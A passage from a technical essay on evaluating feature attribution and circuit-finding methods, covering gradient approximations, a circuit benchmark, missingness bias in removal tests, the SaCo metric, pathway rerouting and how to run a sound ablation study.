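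The estimate can still fail badly, because swapping an activation isn't a small change. For example, suppose a head chooses between two tokens whose match numbers differ by 8 on the base input, so the first token gets 99.97% of the attention. On the source input the difference is −8 and the first token gets 0.03%, so the swap moves nearly all the attention. But the softmax is almost flat at 8, with a slope of 0.0003, so the gradient predicts a change of only $16\times0.0003\approx0.005$. Averaging the slope over ten equal steps from −8 to 8, as Integrated Gradients does, predicts a change of about 0.999, which matches the true change to three decimal places.

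### A benchmark for circuits

Arora and colleagues compared these methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which pairs four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, with tasks such as completing the "Mary" sentence, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, for 12 combinations. Each method ranks the attention heads and MLPs. The test keeps the top-ranked share, sets all other components to their source values and measures how much of the original logit difference remains. The score is 0 when all components are swapped and 1 when none are.

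The benchmark's main measure, CPR, is the area under this curve as the share kept rises from 0.1% to 100%. It resembles an insertion test, and a random order scores about 0.25. CPR gives most of its weight to large circuits, so Arora and colleagues added a measure called compactness. Compactness records how often the right answer still wins, and gives equal weight to each tenfold increase in circuit size. These are averages on the validation set:

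| Method | CPR (high is good) | Compactness (high) |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching (Input×Gradient) | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| RelP | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| RelP, attention weights not held constant | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| Integrated Gradients, 5 steps | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Integrated Gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients, 30 steps | 1.29 | 0.46 |
| Expected Gradients | 1.31 | 0.46 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 |
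| Matryoshka Attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |

Increasing the number of steps from 5 to 10 improved Integrated Gradients a great deal, but going to 30 brought no further improvement. Expected Gradients did as well with a single backward pass per example. It takes the gradient at one random point between the two inputs and relies on averaging over examples instead of over many steps. This saves compute when the aim is a ranking for a whole task, but it wouldn't help with a single prediction.

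RelP, a variant of LRP, makes the same changes to the backward pass as LibraGrad. These changes greatly improved attribution maps for vision transformers but brought only a modest gain here. A likely reason is that RelP holds the attention weights constant, so it gives components no credit for changing where later heads attend.

However, letting the gradient through the attention weights isn't enough. On the "Mary" task with Llama, this change alone lowered RelP's CPR from 1.11 to 0.41. AttnLRP also lets the gradient through but halves it at each multiplication inside attention, and it scored 1.88. As in the LibraGrad ablation, one change to the backward pass made results worse unless it was combined with another.

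Exact activation patching, which the gradient methods approximate, swaps one component at a time in the base run. It had an average CPR of 1.15 over the 12 combinations. Attribution patching scored far lower, so its first-order estimate was a poor substitute for the real swaps. But AttnLRP and Integrated Gradients with 10 steps scored higher than the real swaps. Components can compensate for each other, so ranking them by their individual effects places them too low, as leave-one-out did with the words of long film reviews.

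The score of 0.46 may also understate how well attribution patching works. The same results include a method labelled AtP, a common abbreviation for attribution patching, which scored between 0.77 and 0.95 on the ten combinations with a result. It never exceeded 1, as expected of a method that ranks components by the absolute size of their effect. Such a ranking keeps components that work against the answer, whereas a signed ranking drops them early and can push the logit difference above that of the full model. The choice between signed and absolute gradients matters for circuits too.

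### Learning the ranking

Matryoshka Attribution learns its scores by gradient descent. Each component starts with a score of zero, and training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random number $k$ of components to keep.
2. Turn the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that sum to $k$, so that a component with a higher score gets a higher weight.
3. Run the model with every component's output mixed, according to its weight, from its own value and the source value.
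4. Adjust the scores so that the model favours the base answer more strongly.

The method is closely related to Integrated Gradients. Arora and colleagues prove that, with plain gradient descent, the expected scores after one step are those of Integrated Gradients with extra weight on the middle of the path and the average score subtracted from each. In later steps, the model runs with low-scoring components already mostly swapped out, so the gradient measures what a component contributes alongside the others that remain, instead of in the intact model.

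In an ablation with the same sampling but no learning, the average CPR was 1.33, about the same as for the best gradient methods. Learning raised it to 2.06 with 500 backward passes per task, and to 2.30 with 5,000. On the test set, the learned ranking beat every gradient method on all 12 combinations.

The size of the lead depends on the measure. The learned ranking is optimised for nearly the same quantity that CPR measures, the logit difference that remains when $k$ components are kept. On compactness, it only just beat Integrated Gradients, by 0.48 to 0.47. A CPR of 2.06 also means that the reduced models favoured the right answer about twice as strongly as the full model, on average. When the method ranked individual connections between components, its average CPR reached 6.59, compared with 1.61 for Integrated Gradients with 10 steps. A circuit with such a high score is very good at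 the task but no longer reproduces the model's behaviour, so if faithfulness means matching the model, the target CPR should be 1.

Arora and colleagues also ranked much smaller units, including single MLP neurons and the features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to express a layer's activations as a combination of a few units from a large set. The learned method again had the highest CPR at every level of detail. It either beat Integrated Gradients on compactness or came close behind.

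The method learns its scores for a whole task. It can find the heads that Llama uses for subtraction, two of which also ranked highly for addition and for arithmetic with months. But it can't identify which heads mattered for one particular sum. Attribution patching, Integrated Gradients and AttnLRP can, because they compute a separate attribution for every pair of inputs before averaging.

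## How far can the removal tests be trusted?

Most of the evidence on clipping, layers and altered backward passes comes from removal tests. These tests assume that when hiding a patch lowers the model's output, the model has lost evidence it was using. But the output can also fall because hiding the patch makes the image unlike anything in the training data, even if the model wasn't using that patch as evidence.

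### Lost evidence or a damaged image

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) showed that blacking out patches of ImageNet images pushed the predictions of a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, towards a few unrelated classes, including "maze" and "carton". When they blacked out parts of a flatworm photograph, the network gave a wrong answer, such as "crossword puzzle" or "jigsaw puzzle", whichever patches they hid.

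This bias can make the positive test useless. Jain and colleagues ran the test on maps from LIME, a method that switches image regions on and off and fits a simple model to the results. They compared four maps for each network: its own, one from the same architecture trained with a different random seed, one from a different architecture, and a random one. On the ResNet-50, removing regions in the order given by each map changed the predictions about equally fast.

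Vision transformers seem to avoid this problem, because they can drop a patch's token instead of painting over the patch. When tokens were dropped from a ViT-S, the network's own map changed predictions fastest, the map from its twin came second, and the other two maps had little effect. Retraining with half the patches missing fixed the test for the ResNet-50 but barely changed the results for the ViT-S. Jain and colleagues concluded that dropping tokens avoids the bias without retraining, and *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) removes tokens for the same reason.

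This doesn't settle the matter, because the main comparison changes the network and the removal method together and so can't separate their effects. LIME also has an advantage over gradient maps in a removal test, because it builds its maps by removing regions.

More importantly, dropping tokens works well only when few are removed. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, removed random patches and measured how far a ViT-Base's predictions moved from those on the full image. With less than a quarter of the patches missing, most removal methods kept the predictions close. Beyond that, the predictions drifted with every method, including masking all attention to the missing patches, which affects the remaining tokens exactly as dropping would. A model fine-tuned on images with missing patches drifted less. Both models had lost the same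 patches, so the extra drift probably came from the first model's lack of training on such images rather than from the lost content. In a test that hides 0 to 90% of the image in steps of 10%, seven of the ten measurements are made with more than a quarter of the image hidden.

Testing the fine-tuned model reduces the damage, but that model is no longer quite the one that made the original prediction. Retraining from masked images has another problem, because the new model can learn from the shape of the masked area. When Covert and colleagues retrained a classifier this way, their own method did worse than several baselines in the deletion test. After they removed the position embeddings, it again did best when few patches were deleted, which suggests that the masked areas had revealed where the object was.

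Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) found in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* that masking irrelevant parts of a brain scan could change a ViT's answer from "tumor" to "healthy" with the tumour still visible. They measured the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and intact images. A linear correction of the model's logits often reduced the measured bias more than attention masking did. But hiding a tumour should make "healthy" more likely, so not every shift in class frequencies is bias. The correction is also trained to reproduce the predictions on intact images, so it will tend to restore their class frequencies even when masking has removed the evidence. The result therefore shows that class frequencies still shift under attention masking, but not how much of that shift is bias.

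Models that can't drop tokens still need a filler. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) tested nine fillers on a ViT with 6,000 explanations and found that the ranking of methods in the deletion test depended too much on the filler to be reliable. The insertion ranking was more stable, though less so than on a ResNet-50. *Inpainting the Gaps* (Badisa and Channappayya, 2024) used inpainting to remove whole object parts, which keeps the altered images closer to real photographs. Scores became higher and more consistent across three ways of training a ViT. Inpainting is therefore promising, as long as it doesn't restore the removed evidence.

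Some tokens also matter for reasons that have little to do with their part of the image. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (2025) left the class token and DINOv2's registers, which are extra tokens without a patch, unmasked in its experiments. Masking them caused a massive drop in performance. If a patch token takes on a similar role, removing it can lower performance even if the patch shows only sky. Mehri and colleagues consider the removal of such functions an advantage of token dropping. That makes sense for measuring how much the model depends on a token, but not how much evidence the patch contains.

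Removing patches in random order is the usual control for damage, but it is imperfect. Random removal leaves many small holes, while following a good map often leaves one large hole, and the two may do different amounts of damage. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* calls part of this problem pixel isolation. To make the comparison fairer, it first selects a set of pixels with the attribution method and then hides pixels at random within that set. A map from another image would also be a useful control, since it has a realistic shape but no information about the image being tested.

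### Comparing groups of patches with SaCo

Another problem with removal curves, whatever the filler, is that they hide patches cumulatively, so the effect of later patches depends on which ones are already hidden. The curves also use only the order of the attributions. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a photograph of a linnet, the model's confidence had fallen by more than 0.9 once the top 30% of the pixels were hidden, and it hardly changed afterwards. This happened even with a random map, so AOPC was high for all three maps they compared.

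Their alternative, the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo), tests each group of pixels separately:

1. Rank the pixels by attribution and divide them into $K$ groups of equal size, usually ten.
2. Add up the attributions in each group to get $s_i$.
3. Replace one group at a time with the image's mean colour, leaving the rest intact, and record the fall in the predicted class's probability, $d_i$.
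4. Compare every pair of groups. If the group with the higher attribution has at least as large an effect, add the difference in attribution. Otherwise, subtract it.
5. Divide by the sum of all the differences.

With the groups numbered from the highest attribution to the lowest, this gives

$$\mathrm{SaCo}=\frac{\sum_{i<j}c_{ij}(s_i-s_j)}{\sum_{i<j}(s_i-s_j)},\qquad c_{ij}=\begin{cases}+1&\text{if } d_i\ge d_j\\-1&\text{if } d_i<d_j.\end{cases}$$

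The result lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value is better.

Suppose map A from the zebra example assigns its four patches attributions of 4 for the head, 3 for the flank, 2 for the grass and 1 for the sky. Hiding only the grass lowers the score by 40. Hiding only the head or only the flank doesn't change the score, because either one is enough for the model to recognise the animal.

| Pair | Difference in attribution | Falls in score | Contribution |
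|---|---|---|---|
| Head, flank | 1 | 0, 0 | +1 |
| Head, grass | 2 | 0, 40 | −2 |
| Head, sky | 3 | 0, 0 | +3 |
| Flank, grass | 1 | 0, 40 | −1 |
| Flank, sky | 2 | 0, 0 | +2 |
| Grass, sky | 1 | 40, 0 | +1 |

The contributions add up to 4 and the differences to 10, so SaCo is 0.4. Raising the grass's value from 2 to 2.9 leaves the order unchanged but raises SaCo to 0.74, because the map is now less wrong about the grass. A removal curve would give both versions the same score.

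The example also shows SaCo's main weakness. Like leave-one-out, it misses evidence that several groups share, because it removes groups one at a time. A map that ranked the grass first could score a perfect 1 even if it rated the sky above the zebra's head. SaCo also uses only the order of the measured effects, so a difference in probability of 0.001 counts as much as one of 0.5. However, with ten groups it never hides more than 10% of an image, which is within the range where Covert and colleagues found most removal methods reliable.

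Wu and colleagues tested ten methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with ViT-Base, ViT-Large and DeiT-Base. Random maps scored close to zero on SaCo, which mainly confirms that the metric works as intended, since its expected value for a random map is zero by design. On older metrics, random maps sometimes beat Transformer Attribution and AttCAT. This is more worrying because it shows that those metrics can fail to separate real maps from random ones. Integrated Gradients ranked best on three metrics that remove the most relevant pixels first, but worst on one that removes the least relevant pixels first.

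The number of groups affects the ranking too. These are averages over the three models on ImageNet:

| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAE | 0.604 | 0.456 | 0.365 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.568 | 0.390 | 0.291 |
| AttCAT | 0.318 | 0.363 | 0.362 |
| Rollout | 0.337 | 0.245 | 0.196 |
| Raw attention | 0.320 | 0.184 | 0.141 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.159 | 0.165 | 0.179 |

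With five groups, GAE is far ahead of AttCAT. With 20, they are almost tied, and AttCAT has overtaken Transformer Attribution.

Wu and colleagues also used SaCo to test whether attention-based maps benefit from gradients and from combining all layers. The last layer's attention scored 0.184 without gradients and 0.378 with them. Combining all layers raised these scores to 0.245 and 0.456. Gradients therefore helped about three times as much as the extra layers, and the gain from using both was close to the sum of the separate gains.

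Three of the four scores in this two-by-two ablation are identical to those of raw attention, rollout and GAE in the table above, so the experiment compares whole methods rather than isolating individual factors. GAE differs from rollout in its clipping and scaling as well as its use of the gradient, so the gain of 0.211 between them can't be attributed to the gradient alone.

### High scores through the wrong route

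A map can pass a removal test by making the model reach the right answer in an unusual way. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, call this pathway rerouting. To provoke it, they built Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), which optimises the insertion score directly. EQO learns five masks that keep between 10 and 90% of the image, each contained in the next larger one. The masks blend the image with a plain background, and gradient descent adjusts them to raise the logit of the predicted class. The attribution map is the average of the five masks.

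EQO had the highest insertion score on every network they tested, but its maps were scattered fragments. They used three checks to find out what had happened:

- **Black-input induction.** They gave EQO a completely black image and asked it to produce each of the 999 classes that the model didn't already predict. The image contains no evidence for any of them. If the model predicts the requested class anyway, the mask itself must have created the pattern.
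- **Activation similarity.** They compared the model's internal vectors during the insertion test with those from the intact image, using mean squared error (low is close) and cosine similarity (high is close).
- **Removal of the original support.** They found the internal channels or patch tokens that the original prediction depended on, removed them, and measured what share of the insertion score survived. A high share suggests that the score relies on something else.

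As a remedy, they introduced ClipGrad, which changes the backward pass during optimisation. Its main version sets a gradient to zero whenever following it would push an internal activation further from its value on the intact image. (It shares only its name with the clipping of negative gradients.)

On DeiT-Small, EQO produced the requested class from a black image in 99.5% of cases, and adding ClipGrad reduced this to 0.1%. The other results were:

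| Method | Insertion (high is good) | Deletion (low) | Squared error (low) | Cosine (high) | Share surviving token removal (low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Attribution | 0.488 | 0.171 | 0.186 | 0.860 | 0.364 |
| LeGrad | 0.489 | 0.170 | 0.186 | 0.860 | 0.370 |
| AttnLRP | 0.518 | 0.061 | 0.193 | 0.861 | 0.467 |
| EQO with ClipGrad | 0.609 | 0.165 | 0.116 | 0.918 | 0.397 |
| EQO | 0.844 | 0.184 | 0.260 | 0.826 | 0.453 |

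The black-input result is the most convincing, because a black image contains no evidence of a zebra. The activation results support the same conclusion, though ClipGrad's advantage there is partly built in, since it constrains the activations that the check measures. The token check is much weaker evidence. EQO's share is higher than ClipGrad's, but AttnLRP's is higher still, even though AttnLRP wasn't optimised for insertion. On two convolutional networks, the corresponding channel check separated the methods clearly. About 80% of EQO's insertion score remained, compared with less than half for the others.

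I don't think these results cast much doubt on the scores of GAE or LeGrad. Neither method optimises its map against the insertion test, and LeGrad's activations stayed about as close to the original as those of the other ordinary methods. The risk of misleading scores is greater for methods that learn their maps by training on something close to the test, such as the learned circuit rankings that beat Integrated Gradients on CPR. EQO came first in insertion by a wide margin but had the worst deletion score in the table, so reporting deletion as well as insertion would have given some warning about it.

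### Thirteen methods on eight networks

Even a reliable test can mislead if its results apply to only one kind of network. In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues released a benchmark of 13 methods on eight networks, using the same 1,000 ImageNet images for each. The networks were a ResNet-50, an ordinary ViT-B/16 and six newer designs, including Swin-B, which computes attention within local windows, and two sizes of EfficientViT, which replaces softmax attention with a linear form that needs less computation. The benchmark measured faithfulness, localisation, stability under small changes to the input, concentration of the map and computing time.

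Its box test checks whether the map's highest point falls inside a box around the object. The rank correlation between two networks' orderings of the methods on this test averaged 0.35 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.48). It was only 0.17 between the ResNet-50 and the larger EfficientViT.

| Test and method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak in box, Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
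| Peak in box, Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Peak in box, SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Share in exact outline, Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Share in exact outline, VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.57 |

Grad-CAM++ weights each position by a ratio of higher derivatives, and VarGrad uses the variance of gradients over noisy inputs. Grad-CAM came first or joint first in the box test on the ResNet-50, the ViT and Swin-B. On EfficientViT-B2, it came last of the eleven methods that ran on all eight networks, which someone who chose a method on a ResNet-50 would have had little reason to expect.

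The box scores are inflated because the boxes are large. A random point falls inside the box about 61% of the time, so Grad-CAM's score on EfficientViT-B2 is worse than chance. On three networks Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00, but only 51 to 60% of its total attribution lay inside the object's exact outline, compared with 18% for a random map. This drop can't be due entirely to the boxes, because the box test uses only the highest point of the map, while the outline test uses the whole map.

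Both are tests of plausibility. The benchmark measured faithfulness mainly by faithfulness correlation, which hardly distinguished between the methods. Its averages ranged from −0.072 to 0.085, and a statistical test showed no consistent differences between methods across the networks ($p=0.57$).

The benchmark's settings may be to blame. Each trial changed 224 of the image's 50,176 pixels, less than half a percent, so the model's output may have barely moved. The benchmark also took the absolute value of every map first, which turned evidence against the class into evidence for it. It computed each correlation from only 20 trials. Correlations computed from 20 pairs of unrelated numbers have a standard deviation of about 0.23, almost exactly the spread between images that the benchmark reports.

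With that spread, an average over 1,000 independent images would have a standard error of only 0.007. Yet many averages are at least 0.03 above or below zero. Either the methods differ but their ranking changes between networks, or the benchmark's single random seed caused errors that many images share. Rerunning the benchmark with another seed would help show which explanation is right.

The benchmark didn't include GAE or LeGrad, or use deletion or insertion curves, so it can't confirm or overturn the rankings from those tests. It does show that implementation can greatly affect a method's score. Grad-CAM's average sensitivity to small input changes on ViT-B/16 was 1.94 in the main results and 0.27 in a rerun with different code on 100 images. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the gap to the code and the choice of layer.

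### What a sound ablation study needs

Ablation studies of explanation methods have all these problems and a few of their own. One is choosing a setting with the same metric and images used for the reported results. Suppose 12 layers are equally good, and each layer's measured score has an independent random error of 0.5 points. The highest-scoring layer will look about 0.8 points better than it is. Errors on the same images are usually correlated, which reduces this bias, but many differences between methods are no larger than 0.8 points.

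DEX-AR's evaluation chooses the best threshold for each image. This also inflates the scores, though doing this for every method keeps the comparison even.

A new method can also seem better because it was the only one tuned. In the LeGrad paper, Bousselham and colleagues ran Grad-CAM on the layer that had worked best in testing, which makes LeGrad's lead more credible. Nishankar and colleagues deliberately used standard layers without tuning. This fairly tests what users get by default, but it doesn't show how good Grad-CAM can be.

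Small differences between removal-test scores need error bars. On CIFAR-10, *Token Transformation Matters* (2024) reports a positive-test score of 37.14 for its method and 37.77 for GAE, without error bars in the table. An accuracy of about 37% on all 10,000 test images would have a standard error of up to 0.5 points, so a gap of 0.63 could be sampling error. The method's lead in the negative test, 74.90 against 71.67, is much less likely to be.

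Both variants explain the same images, so the error bar should be calculated from the difference between their scores on each image. If $d_i$ is now that difference on image $i$, the standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of the $d_i$ divided by $\sqrt n$. For example, suppose each variant's scores have a standard deviation of 30 points across images, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.9. With 1,000 images, treating the scores as independent gives a standard error of 1.3 points, while the paired calculation gives 0.4. Papers that omit this calculation may therefore miss real effects as well as report false ones.

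Paired errors account only for uncertainty from the choice of images. Methods that add noise or sample masks also need to be run with several random seeds. Conclusions about an architecture need tests on several trained models, because two networks with the same design can use different evidence. In the test by Jain and colleagues, a map from a twin ViT did worse than the network's own map.

Covert and colleagues come closer to a good standard than most, since they report 95% intervals and a random baseline, and repeated their comparison on four sizes of ViT. The baseline was useful because Grad-CAM did not always beat it. Grad-CAM's insertion score was below that of a random order on a set of ten ImageNet classes (0.914 against 0.951), but clearly above it on bone X-rays (0.899 against 0.849).

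A sound ablation of clipping in LeGrad could work as follows:

1. Keep the code fixed and vary three choices separately: whether to clip, whether to use one layer or all of them, and whether the score comes from the final output or from each layer's own tokens. This gives eight variants.
2. Choose any remaining settings, such as the single layer, on separate images, with the same effort for every variant and baseline. Then freeze them.
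3. Run the positive and negative tests with dropped tokens and with at least one filler. Report the results up to 25% hidden separately from the full curve.
4. Include a random order and maps borrowed from other images as controls.
5. Add a test that hides patches separately, such as SaCo with several group sizes, and a black-input check for any method that optimises its map.
6. Report paired intervals for each effect and interaction, on several models with different training.

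This need not take much compute. With 5,000 images, two orders and ten steps per curve, testing the eight variants takes 800,000 forward passes for each combination of model and way of hiding patches. Testing a single method on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images takes a million.
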